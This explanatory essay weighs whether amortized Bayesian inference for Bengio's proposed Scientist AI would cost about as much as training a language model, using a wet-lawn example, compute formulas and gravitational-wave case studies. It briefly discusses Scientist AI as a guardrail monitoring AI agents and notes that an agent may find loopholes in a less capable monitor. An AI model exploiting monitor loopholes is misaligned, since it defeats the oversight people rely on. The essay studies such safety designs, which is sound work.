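# Does amortization make posterior inference cost about as much as ordinary training?

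## Posterior inference, amortization and what it costs to train a language model

Bayesian inference is a method for calculating how probable each possible explanation of some evidence is. It combines how plausible each explanation was beforehand with how well it predicts the evidence, giving a new set of probabilities called the posterior. The calculation is easy when there are few explanations. But the number of possible combinations grows so fast as unknowns are added that no computer can go through them all, so practitioners usually approximate the posterior.

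Amortized inference methods do most of their computation while training a neural network, which can then approximate posteriors quickly. Scientist AI, a system proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, depends on amortized inference at very large scale. Its proponents expect the training to cost about as much as training a language model.

### Bayes' rule and the wet grass

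Write X for an explanation and y for the evidence. Bayes' rule is then

P(X | y) = P(y | X) × P(X) / P(y)

P(X) is the prior, the probability of the explanation before the evidence came in. P(y | X) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if the explanation is true. P(X | y) is the posterior.

Suppose the grass is wet this morning. Rain could have done it, or the sprinkler, or both. *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks*, an online tutorial, works through this case with one more unknown, whether the sky was cloudy, because clouds make rain more likely and the sprinkler less likely. Its numbers come out like this:

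| What happened | Prior | Chance of wet grass | Prior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain only | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.3690 |
| Sprinkler only | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.1890 |
| Both | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.0891 |
| Neither | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.6471, which is the total probability of wet grass, P(y) in the formula. It is usually called the normalizing constant, because dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities sum to 1. Rain appears in two rows, so the probability that it rained is (0.3690 + 0.0891) / 0.6471, or about 0.71. The same calculation gives 0.43 for the sprinkler. The two probabilities add up to more than 1 because both can happen on the same night. Before anyone looked at the lawn, the probabilities were 0.50 for rain and 0.30 for the sprinkler.

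Adding the two rain rows gives the probability of rain whatever the sprinkler did. This is called marginalization, which means summing over the unknowns that the question leaves out. The table's 0.41 for "rain only" was already marginalized over the sky, by adding 0.36 for cloudy nights and 0.05 for clear ones. Sky, rain and sprinkler are all latent variables here, meaning that nobody observed them and they have to be inferred.

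### Why the sum gets out of hand

Three yes/no unknowns have eight joint settings, and each further unknown doubles the count. Thirty unknowns have about 1.07 billion settings, which a computer can still check one by one. A hundred have about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take about 40,000 years to check at a billion billion settings per second. Three hundred have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

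Real questions easily reach such numbers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same lawn example to show that the difficulty lies in only one direction. The probability of wet grass given rain is easy to state, but the probability of rain given wet grass requires a sum over every combination of possible causes, such as snow, sleet and sprinklers, including causes not mentioned in the question.

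The unknown can also be a whole theory. In the scheme Bengio and colleagues describe, a theory's prior probability falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its prior probability. The scheme then makes a prediction by averaging the predictions of all theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. But even at 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of ordinary text, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible descriptions, too many to list, let alone score.

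These counts assume brute force, but the problem's structure can reduce them greatly. If each unknown depends directly on only a few others, one can do the sum in pieces and reuse the partial results, a technique called variable elimination. The *Brief Introduction* gives the saving in storage. A full table for n yes/no variables needs on the order of 2ⁿ numbers, but this falls to n × 2ᵏ if none has more than k direct causes. For 300 variables with three causes each, that is 2,400 numbers. The running time of exact methods grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster of variables that one has to handle together. These methods therefore need little computation for a chain of loosely linked causes, but remain impractical when most variables affect most others.

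### A fresh computation for each query

The classic way to avoid computing the sum is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples from the posterior without needing the normalizing constant. The algorithm starts from one setting of the unknowns. At each step it proposes a new setting and accepts it with some probability; otherwise it keeps the current one (*Decomposition Bounds for MCMC with Mixture Targets*, 2026). In the simplest version, it always accepts a proposal whose prior times likelihood is higher than the current setting's, and accepts a lower one with probability equal to the new value divided by the current value. The normalizing constant would divide both values, so it cancels. As the run gets longer, the share of steps spent at each setting approaches that setting's posterior probability.

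In the lawn example, suppose each step can change only one thing and the run starts at "rain only", which scores 0.3690. Turning the sprinkler on leads to "both", which scores 0.0891, so the algorithm accepts that change 24% of the time. It never accepts removing the rain, because that leads to "neither", which scores zero. The only path from "rain only" to "sprinkler only" therefore goes through "both". Suppose the sprinkler also has a very reliable rain sensor, so that "both" scores a millionth of what "rain only" does. "Rain only" and "sprinkler only" are still good explanations, but the algorithm will need to try turning the sprinkler on about a million times before it accepts the change.

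Each of those two explanations is a mode, a separate region of high posterior probability, and MCMC's best-known weakness is that it moves slowly between modes. According to the survey *MCMC for multi-modal distributions* (2025), standard methods are slow to find modes or move between them, even in low dimensions. *Time-complexity of sampling from a multimodal distribution using sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) cites the Arrhenius law, under which a sampler that drifts downhill with some random noise takes time of about e^(C/ε) to move between modes. Here ε is the temperature, which is low when the distribution has sharp peaks, and C is a constant that depends on the problem. Halving the temperature squares the time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

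The exponential delay affects simple local samplers, but not every method that uses random steps. The same paper proves that sequential Monte Carlo, which takes a population of samples through gradually falling temperatures, can sample from a landscape with two wells in time polynomial in 1/ε, under certain assumptions about the wells. *Decomposition Bounds for MCMC with Mixture Targets* also finds that changing the temperature can speed up sampling substantially when the modes are far apart.

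All of these methods require a new run for new evidence. That is tolerable for one dataset but much less so for many. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) gives the example of a NASA satellite that takes about a million measurements of light spectra a day, each of which needs its own Bayesian estimate of carbon dioxide.

### Paying once

Amortized inference trains a network once to output approximate posterior answers, then uses it for every later query instead of running MCMC again. This spreads the computation used for training over all those queries. The network, called an inference network, may return probabilities or sampled explanations.

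In the lawn example, a network can learn the right answer from simulated cases, without anyone computing the marginalization sum. Suppose we simulate 10,000 nights from the tutorial's model, drawing the sky, then the sprinkler and the rain, then the state of the grass. We train the network to predict the probability of rain from the state of the grass alone, using a penalty that is lowest on average when the predicted probability matches the actual frequency. About 6,471 of the simulated mornings will have wet grass, and it will have rained on about 4,581 of those. The penalty for wet grass is therefore lowest at a prediction of 0.71, the same probability that Bayes' rule gives.

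This recipe doesn't go through all the joint settings, so it can run with 300 unknowns as well as with three. The compute it needs depends on the size of the network and the number of simulated cases used for training. The number of cases needed for accurate answers is harder to determine in advance. The recipe also needs a simulator that produces the hidden causes along with the evidence, which is easy to write for a lawn but much harder for most problems.

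The gain in speed comes with a weaker guarantee. MCMC converges to the correct posterior if it runs long enough, while a trained network keeps whatever errors its training left in it. *A Statistical Assessment of Amortized Inference Under Signal-to-Noise Variation and Distribution Shift* (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) describes amortized inference as heavy computation up front, after which each answer takes negligible computation. It adds that accuracy degrades when the process that generates new data differs from the one used in training. For example, a network trained on simulated nights in Seattle may do badly in Phoenix.

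Zammit-Mangion and colleagues illustrate amortization with BLOOM, a large open language model. Training it used an estimated 433 megawatt-hours over nearly four months, about what 72 Australian households use in a year. Generating a piece of text with the trained model takes far less energy than boiling water for a cup of tea. But BLOOM learned to continue text rather than infer hidden causes, so the example shows how energy use is split between training and later use, and is little evidence of how hard posterior inference is to learn.

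### How to price a training run

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from an enormous amount of text. Its parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. Training computation is usually measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a simple rule estimates the total well enough for most purposes.

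When the network processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, the cost of the forward pass, and it is roughly what generating a token costs too. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the error would change with each parameter and with each intermediate value in the network. Each of those two calculations costs as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOPs and the total comes to 6. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives the figure from the matrix multiplications, and EleutherAI, an AI research group, gives the same split. In symbols, with P parameters and D training tokens:

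training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens thus takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Generating one token with it takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, so the training run uses about as much compute as generating 45 trillion tokens.

The rule leaves out attention, the part of the network that compares each token with the others in its context. This hardly matters at ordinary context lengths. How To Scale Your Model estimates that in a network about 8,000 units wide, attention takes as much computation as everything else combined only when the context reaches about 64,000 tokens. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, P must count only the parameters active for a token.

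To convert FLOPs into dollars, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, divides the FLOPs by the speed a chip actually achieves, which gives chip-hours, and multiplies by the hourly price. It assumes a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second per chip. If chips run at 40% of that peak and cost $2 an hour (both round assumptions), training the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 4.4 million chip-hours, or about $9 million.

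Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, provides a rough check on this. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, a low-precision estimate inferred from benchmark scores. Under the same assumptions, that training run would cost about $50 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost at "a few $10M's".

As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, some 80 times the compute of the 70-billion-parameter example. Under the assumptions above, it would cost around $700 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Grok 4 is a 2025 model, so the largest run completed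 by now is probably bigger than the largest on record.

All of these prices cover only the final run, not the experiments that lead up to it. They also vary widely, which matters for any claim that a method costs about as much as training a language model. A method that needed ten times the compute would raise the cost of the $9 million run to $90 million, which is well within what companies already spend, and the cost of the $700 million run to $7 billion.

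### Scientist AI

Bengio and his coauthors proposed Scientist AI in 2025 as an alternative to AI agents, and LawZero, the nonprofit institute he founded, is developing it. The system is meant to estimate the probability that statements about the world are true, without pursuing goals of its own. Its training data distinguish claims from facts. An article reporting that a drug works enters the data as "this article claimed that the drug works", while whether the drug works remains a latent variable. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a neural network called the Predictor takes a statement and a context and returns a probability, which should approximate the posterior given the whole dataset. The Predictor can answer directly or average over latent statements that another component, the Explainer, proposes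 for the question, such as the steps of a proof sketch for a mathematical conjecture. The designers intend the system for scientific research and as a guardrail that would withhold an answer or block another AI's action when the Predictor's estimate of harm is too high.

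## What proponents of Scientist AI claim about cost, and their argument

Bengio made his most direct statement about cost in a 2026 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He said Scientist AI would be trained with the same tools as today's language models. It would use stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps, and transformers or whatever architecture works best. Only the training objective and data preparation would differ. He therefore didn't expect the cost to be "really significantly different", although someone would still have to pay for building the system and scaling it up.

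Rob Wiblin, the host, inferred from this that a company using Scientist AI to monitor an ordinary AI agent would need about twice the compute, because it would train two equally capable models instead of one. Bengio called that "roughly right" and added that a company already doubles its costs if it monitors an agent with a second full-size language model.

### Three claims in one estimate

In the formula for training compute, 6 × P × D, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Reusing the architecture and training method leaves the 6 about the same. This supports the claim that one training step of the inference network takes about as much compute as one step of a language model, but doesn't fully establish it, because a step may have to cover more text. When Scientist AI learns from an article reporting that a drug works, the Explainer also proposes latent statements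 that might account for the report, and the Predictor has to assign probabilities to them.

The accuracy claim is that a training run of language-model size brings the network close enough to the posterior. Whether it does depends on the number of parameters, P, and training tokens, D, and using the same tools as ordinary training doesn't establish how large either must be. The claim about queries is that answering them takes little compute once training is done, and this compute is separate from what training uses.

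The doubling in cost that Wiblin describes depends on both the step-cost claim and the accuracy claim. If training a sufficiently accurate Scientist AI takes k times the compute of training the agent it monitors, the company pays for the equivalent of 1 + k training runs of the agent. The cost doubles if k is 1 and rises elevenfold if k is 10.

It is also possible that k is below 1. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail needs less compute because it specializes in predicting harm, whereas an agent built on the same principles would need about as much as the best current models. But he said that an agent may find loopholes in a monitor less intelligent than itself. Any saving therefore depends on how much general ability it takes to predict harm, and Bengio gave no figure for that.

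### How the claim developed

The query-cost claim is the oldest of the three. In *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* (2023), Bengio and Hu described amortization as using a lot of compute in training to make inference fast. They compared it to a scientist who practises problem-solving in school for two decades and gradually gets much faster at answering hard questions in her field. They expected the inference network to be very large and to need a great many examples, but did not compare its compute requirements with a language model's.

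In May 2023, Bengio wrote in *AI Scientists* that large networks trained on huge numbers of examples could approximate Bayesian calculations very well. He described convergence to the right answers as guaranteed if the networks keep growing and training for longer. How to train them most efficiently was still an open question.

The question was still open in 2024. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Bengio argued that a larger network and longer training can improve the approximation as far as one likes, without more data. He also named the "known inefficiency" of posterior inference as something his research would have to overcome.

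Bengio and colleagues state the query-cost claim most clearly in their February 2025 paper, where they write that amortization replaces the cost of inference for each query with the cost of training the network once. They hedge the size of the gain, writing only that the cost at run time "can be much lower". They also acknowledge that researchers had tried these methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model to generate.

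The comparison with language models came later, first in the 2026 interview and then in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which appeared in July. The table shows who made each claim.

| Source | Step cost | Accuracy | Query cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and Hu, 2023 | No comparison with language models | Larger networks approximate better | Fast answers in exchange for expensive training |
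| Bengio, 2023 | No comparison | Converges with size and training time; efficient training still open | No estimate |
| Bengio, 2024 | No comparison | Improves with size and training time; inefficiency still to overcome | No estimate; extra sampling for hard questions |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | No comparison | Converges as compute grows; no amount given | "Can be much lower" than running inference for each query |
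| 80,000 Hours interview, 2026 | Same architectures and gradient descent | Implied by the similar total cost | No estimate |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Same architectures, dataset and compute, in an untested argument | Assumed in the limit of unlimited training | No estimate |

The accuracy claim has less support than the other two. Proponents have often said that enough compute will bring the network close to the posterior. They have only implied that an ordinary training budget is enough, when Bengio said he expected a similar total cost and agreed with Wiblin's suggestion of a doubling.

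### Short rules, hard questions

The positive case starts from the difference between knowing how something works and being able to answer questions about it. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, but no computer can work out perfect play. The board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which makes about 10¹⁷² possible arrangements. Even strong play takes a comparatively large neural network.

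Bengio and colleagues see the same pattern in physics, where a small "world model" needs a big "inference machine". The basic equations are very short, so a modest number of well-chosen experiments could in principle identify them. But predicting a molecule's properties from those equations takes large networks or simulations that require a lot of computation.

They therefore propose to learn the two separately. Real data would only have to identify the world model, and a short theory doesn't take much data to identify. Suppose one theory takes 1,000 more bits to write down than a rival, and each bit halves the prior. The longer theory then starts out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable. Each independent observation halves that ratio if the longer theory gives it twice the probability its rival does. After 1,000 such observations the theories are equally probable, and after ten more the longer one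 is about a thousand times more probable. The amount of evidence needed grows with the length of the theory, however many questions people later ask about it.

A language model, in contrast, learns the inference machine directly, by imitating text. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is why it needs so much text. They point out that Wikipedia, or even all the world's scientific publications, is small compared with the datasets companies use to train language models.

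A world model can supply training examples for the inference machine. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, became superhuman by learning from games it generated from the rules, whereas a program that only imitates human games has no examples better than those of the best human players. Bengio and Hu call such generated examples "fake" and note that only computing power limits their number. Having so many examples also prevents overfitting, in which a large network memorizes a limited dataset instead of learning the pattern behind it. In the formula for training compute, the supply of text limits a language model's D, and synthetic data removes that limit.

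This is a good argument that Scientist AI could get by with less real-world data, but a much weaker one about compute. If anything, the Go example suggests that inference takes most of the compute, since someone who has the complete rules must still train a large network on many generated games. Removing the ceiling on D also does not establish how large D has to be.

Go is also an unusually favourable case because its rules are already known. Bengio and colleagues concede that methods with a separate world model have generally done less well when they must learn that model from data. One reason is that a program can exploit mistakes in the learned model and find "false treasures" that exist only in the simulation. They expect a Bayesian world model to reduce this problem, because it considers several theories and is less likely to be confidently wrong. That would make the synthetic examples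 more trustworthy, but they would have to be generated from many theories.

### A target with only one solution

The other main argument concerns the training objective, the quantity that training is meant to minimize. Ordinary training often has many equally good solutions. If two explanations fit the data equally well, a network can put all its confidence in one of them without penalty. Proponents want an objective that is minimized only when the network gives every explanation its correct posterior probability.

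The wet lawn example shows how an objective can have just one solution. Prior times likelihood was 0.3690 for "rain only", 0.1890 for "sprinkler only", 0.0891 for both and zero for neither. Suppose the objective penalizes a network whenever its probabilities are not in those proportions. To avoid a penalty, the network must make "rain only" 1.95 times as probable as "sprinkler only" and match the other ratios too. Since the probabilities must also sum to 1, the only solution is 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 and 0, which is the posterior. As with MCMC, this doesn't require knowing the normalizing constant.

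Bengio and colleagues mention an exception for questions that assume something impossible. The conditional probability is then zero divided by zero, so every answer satisfies the objective. The designers would have to exclude such questions.

A unique solution makes additional compute more useful because it gives training a well-defined target, but uniqueness doesn't determine how much compute is needed to reach it. For example, a ten-digit combination lock has only one solution among ten billion possible combinations.

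Proponents reply that a neural network doesn't have to try every explanation. It can learn regularities and use them to evaluate explanations it has never seen, which Bengio considers its main advantage over MCMC. He cites language models as evidence because they already learn very complicated conditional distributions. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he added that the new form of training is much closer to pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, than to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its outputs. He said pretraining works better than reinforcement learning.

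This is probably the best support for the accuracy claim, but it is still an argument from analogy. When a language model predicts the next token, the correct token is in the text, whereas the data doesn't show whether most latent statements are true, so success at predicting text may not carry over to them.

The target might also be easier to reach than the word "posterior" suggests. Bengio and colleagues expect a system with limited compute to favour theories that take little compute to use. Quantum physics covers all of chemistry in principle, but using it to predict the behaviour of a large molecule takes too much computation. A network using it would estimate the probability of the data badly, and usually too low, so quantum physics would lose posterior weight to an approximate chemical theory. For larger systems, chemistry would lose weight to biology in the same way. On this view,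 Scientist AI would use the best theories its compute allows, as human scientists do. That makes the accuracy claim more plausible but also harder to test, because the network's limitations help determine which theories get the most posterior weight.

### What the 2026 paper assumes about training

*Safety from Honesty* turns much of this into formal statements, which makes it easier to see what is proved. Its Requirement 3.34 concerns the training objective, written J. For a Predictor Q and the true posterior Pₙ, where n is the number of observations in the dataset, it demands that

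J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q

This is the unique solution again. Any future design has to meet this condition, and Bengio and colleagues don't commit to a particular J.

Assumption 4.13 is that enough training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on nearly all the queries users ask after training. More precisely, as the amount of training t grows, some error margin δₜ shrinks to zero, and so does the share of these queries on which the Predictor misses the posterior by more than δₜ.

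Assumption 4.13 doesn't specify how fast the margin falls, and how much training is needed depends on that rate. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the designers want 0.01. The assumption holds whether the margin falls as 1/√t or as 1/log₁₀ t. At the first rate, they need 100 times as much training, but at the second they have to go from t = 10¹⁰ to t = 10¹⁰⁰, which is impossible.

Bengio and colleagues use the assumption to prove that confident mistakes become rare. At one setting of their definition, the Predictor makes such a mistake if it gives a statement more than a 95% chance when the posterior gives it less than 90%, or less than a 5% chance when the posterior gives it more than 10%. Every such mistake is an error of more than 0.05. Once δₜ falls below 0.05, the assumption implies that the share of queries with such errors shrinks to zero. The proof is sound, but it assumes convergence,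 so it can't be evidence that a particular budget is enough.

The paper's guarantees hold "with enough data and computation", and corrections for finite compute are outside its scope. The paper leaves to future work the measurement of what it calls computational uncertainty, the part of the error that more computation would remove. It also lists efficient approximation of the posterior as an open research problem.

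### What "the same compute" means in Claim 4.9

The closest thing to a formal cost claim is the phrase "the same dataset and compute as standard LLMs", in the argument for Claim 4.9. It is there to address the worry that a system trained on statements about the world might lose the ability to predict text, though out of context it could be mistaken for the accuracy claim.

Bengio and colleagues argue that one can recover next-token predictions from the Predictor. Suppose a document begins "The trial showed that the drug". For each possible next word, one can construct a statement that is true if the document continues with that word, whatever comes after it. If the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.6 to the statement for "works", 0.3 to the one for "failed", and divides the remaining 0.1 among the statements for all other words, those probabilities form a next-word prediction like a language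 model's. Marking text as something a person claimed adds information and removes none, so a good Predictor should still have what it needs to make such predictions.

The claim applies to any Predictor that "approximates its training target well". It is therefore a claim that a network already close to the posterior could also predict text. The accuracy claim instead needs an argument that a language model's budget is enough to produce a network close to the posterior.

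Predicting text may take the Predictor more compute than it takes a language model. A language model scores its whole vocabulary in one forward pass. Asking the Predictor about 100,000 possible tokens one at a time would take 100,000 queries, and therefore much more compute unless the network shares most of the work between them. Claim 4.9 is about what the Predictor could express in principle, so this doesn't count against it. Bengio and colleagues call the claim an engineering requirement and say they have not verified empirically whether current training procedures meet it.

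### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues raise the most obvious objection themselves, which is that a system that only approximates Bayesian inference may not deserve much trust. They reply that guarantees in learning theory are usually asymptotic, that the Explainer can reduce errors at run time, and that the system can leave a safety margin for the errors that remain. If it is too uncertain, it should decline to answer.

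The margin connects safety to the amount of training compute. Suppose a guardrail has to block any action with a posterior probability of harm of 1% or more. If the Predictor's estimates may be off by up to 0.3 percentage points, the guardrail can allow actions that the Predictor puts below 0.7%. If they may be off by a full point, no estimate is low enough and the guardrail has to block everything. The reply works for safety as long as the margin is correct, but a poorly trained Predictor would make the guardrail too restrictive to be useful. "Close enough" in the accuracy claim therefore has to mean accurate enough for a margin that leaves the system useful, and the threshold for rare, severe harms might be far below 1%.

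Wiblin also worried about how the system would generalize. Verified facts come mostly from mathematics, computing and the hard sciences, and he could imagine the system either generalizing well from these to psychology or politics, or "completely falling apart". Bengio answered that it would fail by being unsure, giving probabilities far from 0 and 1, which is what one wants from an honest system. That describes a network near the posterior, but Bengio warned in 2024 that a network that misses plausible explanations can be confidently wrong about harm. The 2026 paper also acknowledges that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be overconfident on some rare queries. Too little training could therefore cause false confidence as well as doubt.

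Bengio claims more than equal cost. He told 80,000 Hours that, with the same data and compute, he would expect Scientist AI to be more capable than a standard model, because it would reason in a more structured way and learn causes that stay the same when circumstances change. Wiblin doubted this, since AI companies would presumably be investing heavily in the approach if it were true. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept the companies focused on small improvements to their current recipe. The lack of investment is consistent with both Wiblin's doubt and Bengio's reply, so it is weak evidence about the cost.

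### The prototypes and the money for them

Experiments could answer more of this question than further theory could. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with several governments. Bengio was fairly confident that funding would soon reach hundreds of millions. He thought this would pay for a proof of concept, but that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions.

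That figure is hard to use as a test of the claim. The largest known training run would cost around $700 million under the assumptions used earlier, and a developer also has to pay for staff and preliminary experiments. "Billions" could therefore cover a training run that costs the same as a frontier language model's or several times as much.

LawZero plans two kinds of prototype. One is a small model, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, trained from scratch with the new objective and data format. The researchers would compare it with an existing open model of the same size trained on the same data. The other is an existing language model trained further with the new objective. The second kind would be cheaper and more capable, but it would lose the mathematical guarantees, which require training from scratch.

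The small models could provide a good deal of evidence about cost. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²³ FLOPs, or roughly $1.3 million at the prices assumed earlier. Even if Scientist AI needed ten times as much compute, LawZero could afford the $13 million run with the money it had already raised, and would see the difference. It would have to report how much compute each model needed to reach the same performance. Bengio described the comparison mainly as a test of honesty and capability.

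The capability half of that test has already run into a problem. In LawZero's early experiments, most of the open models scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on any data. Bengio suspects that their developers had tuned them too closely to those benchmarks. If so, a drop in scores after training with the new objective could reflect lost benchmark tuning, a real loss of ability, or both, and LawZero will need other tests to tell them apart.

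## Where amortization already saves computation

Until LawZero publishes such a comparison, the best evidence for its claims about compute comes from fields that already use amortized inference. Astronomers use it to work out what produced a gravitational wave, and data scientists use it to predict missing entries in tables. Both groups train their networks on simulated examples, which makes training unusually simple.

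### Training on simulated pairs

The method is to draw a hidden cause X from the prior, run a simulator to get data y from X, and train a network to recover X from y. The 10,000 simulated nights in the lawn example were such pairs of X and y. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for amortized inference, names a simulator as the only requirement.

The network outputs a probability q(X | y) for each possible cause. The usual penalty is the log loss, −log q(X | y), where X is the cause that the simulator actually used. To see why this leads to the posterior, take all the simulated pairs that have the same data y. The simulator produces each pair with probability P(X) × P(y | X), which by Bayes' rule equals P(y) × P(X | y). Among the pairs with this y, the causes therefore occur in the posterior's proportions, even though nobody has calculated the posterior. The average penalty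 for this y is

−Σ P(X | y) log q(X | y) = −Σ P(X | y) log P(X | y) + Σ P(X | y) log [P(X | y) / q(X | y)]

where each sum runs over all causes. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network. The second term, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if q equals the posterior and positive otherwise. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the network outputs the posterior.

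On wet mornings in the lawn model, rain has a posterior probability of 0.71. A network that outputs 0.71 has an average log loss of 0.604, using natural logarithms. The loss rises to 0.693 for an output of 0.5 and to 0.747 for an output of 0.9.

Training on simulated pairs also avoids MCMC's trouble with separate modes, such as "rain only" and "sprinkler only" on the lawn with the rain sensor. The simulator draws each night independently, so both explanations appear in the training data in the right proportions. A network that gives either one a probability near zero has a very high log loss.

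Each training step takes one forward and one backward pass, as in ordinary supervised training, because the simulator supplies the correct answer along with the data. *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (2026) describes the method as supervised learning on simulated pairs. Wherever a simulator is available, a training step therefore takes about as much computation as an ordinary one, apart from running the simulations. Developers can limit that extra computation by reusing simulations. In *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation*, Su, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated three million signals and went through them 450 times, for a total of 1.35 billion training examples, counting repeats.

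### The break-even number of queries

Suppose training takes T hours of computation, a conventional method such as MCMC takes m hours per query, and the trained network takes a hours per query. After N queries the conventional method has used N × m hours and the network has used T + N × a. The two are equal at

N = T / (m − a)

If training takes 100 GPU-hours (a GPU is the kind of chip that runs most neural networks), each MCMC run takes 1 GPU-hour, and each network answer takes almost no computation, the network starts to save computation after about 100 queries. The satellite that takes a million measurements a day would reach that number in about nine seconds. If each answer needs half a GPU-hour of correction, the number rises to 200, and if correction takes as long as MCMC, the network never saves computation.

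The same formula applies to a large language model. The 70-billion-parameter training run described earlier took about 4.4 million chip-hours. If each query would otherwise need one chip-hour of MCMC, the run would start to save compute overall after about 4.4 million queries, or four to five from each of a million users. Scientist AI is thus unlikely to fail for lack of queries. But the formula applies only if both methods are accurate enough to use, so it can't support the accuracy claim.

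### Gravitational waves

When two black holes merge, they send out ripples in space that detectors on Earth record. Astronomers want the posterior over about 15 unknowns, including the two masses, the spins, the distance and the position in the sky. A conventional sampler simulates a signal for each set of values it tries and compares it with the recording. *BilbyFlow* (Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can take millions of comparisons and hours to days per event.

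*Real-time gravitational-wave science with neural posterior estimation* (2021) introduced DINGO, a network that cut inference time from about a day to 20 seconds per event. Its posteriors for eight real events agreed closely with those from standard software.

They were still approximations, and astronomers now usually correct them. *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022) weights each of the network's samples by prior times likelihood, divided by the probability the network gave that sample. Samples the network proposes too often count for less. If the efficiency, meaning the share of samples that remains useful after weighting, is 1%, then 100,000 samples from the network are worth about 1,000 from the true posterior. The network draws its samples in seconds, so the correction takes up most of the time per event.

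The table shows running times for three real events. Conventional sampling here means nested sampling, which, like MCMC, starts from scratch for each event.

| Network and event | Training, on one GPU | Network plus correction | Conventional sampling | Break-even by running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BilbyFlow, GW200216 (Pinchbeck and colleagues) | 96 hours | 30 minutes | About 4 hours | 28 events |
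| DINGO-TGR, GW150914 (Su and colleagues) | 67.5 hours | 38 minutes | 177 hours | 1 event |
| DINGO-TGR, GW250114 (Su and colleagues) | About 67 hours | 4.4 hours | 238 hours | 1 event |

DINGO-TGR solves a harder problem than the original DINGO because it infers six extra unknowns, which measure possible departures from Einstein's theory of gravity. Its results closely matched those of conventional methods for both events.

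The biggest saving came from repeating the analysis on many signals. GW150914 showed a slight departure from Einstein's theory, and Su and colleagues wanted to know how often noise alone would produce one as large. They ran the same network on 1,000 simulated signals that obeyed the theory, and 11.5% showed a departure at least as large. The median analysis took 10.5 minutes, so the whole set took about a week of computing. Conventional sampling would have taken 177 hours per signal, or 20 years in total. The set included only signals on which the correction worked reasonably well, leaving more than 100 effective samples.

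Running times overstate the network's advantage, however, because its correction step used 128 processor cores and the conventional runs used 32 or 64. Su and colleagues report that the correction took 74 hours of processor time for GW150914, compared with 499 for conventional sampling, and 521 hours for GW250114, compared with 1,485. For GW250114, the network's analysis produced only 1,037 effective samples, whereas conventional sampling produced 6,153. The conventional method therefore used about half as much reported processor time per effective sample. However, it left most of its cores idle, so the comparison is more favorable to the network if one counts the hardware reserved.

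Performance also varies between events. Pinchbeck and colleagues applied BilbyFlow to 38 real events and reached an efficiency above 1% on 29 of them. Those 29 took at most an hour and a half each, while the other nine took up to 35 hours. No single property of the events explained most of the failures, and the network seemed undertrained everywhere. But longer training on the same simulations showed early signs of overfitting, so the researchers suspect that they need more varied data rather than more training.

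### What a wider range of questions costs

Scientist AI would have to answer questions of every kind, so it matters what happens when one network covers more cases. The evidence from astronomy is mixed. Su and colleagues trained a separate network for each of their two events, and used a narrower range of masses and spins for the louder event to concentrate the network's training on that range.

*Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that analyses a merger of two neutron stars in about one second, compared with two hours for the best conventional method that makes no approximations. The network reproduced the published results for both real events the researchers tried. The paper also measures more directly how much efficiency is lost when a network has to handle a wider range of conditions.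 In one test with simulated signals, networks trained for a single noise level had an average efficiency of 57%, compared with 25% for a network trained to handle all the noise levels of an observing run.

Dax and colleagues also had to simplify the problem by hand, because neutron-star signals last for minutes and the full problem was too hard for existing networks. They used the known physics of the signal to compress the data about a hundredfold, and split the range of masses into narrow slices. A general reasoner would have no comparable formula for simplifying most questions.

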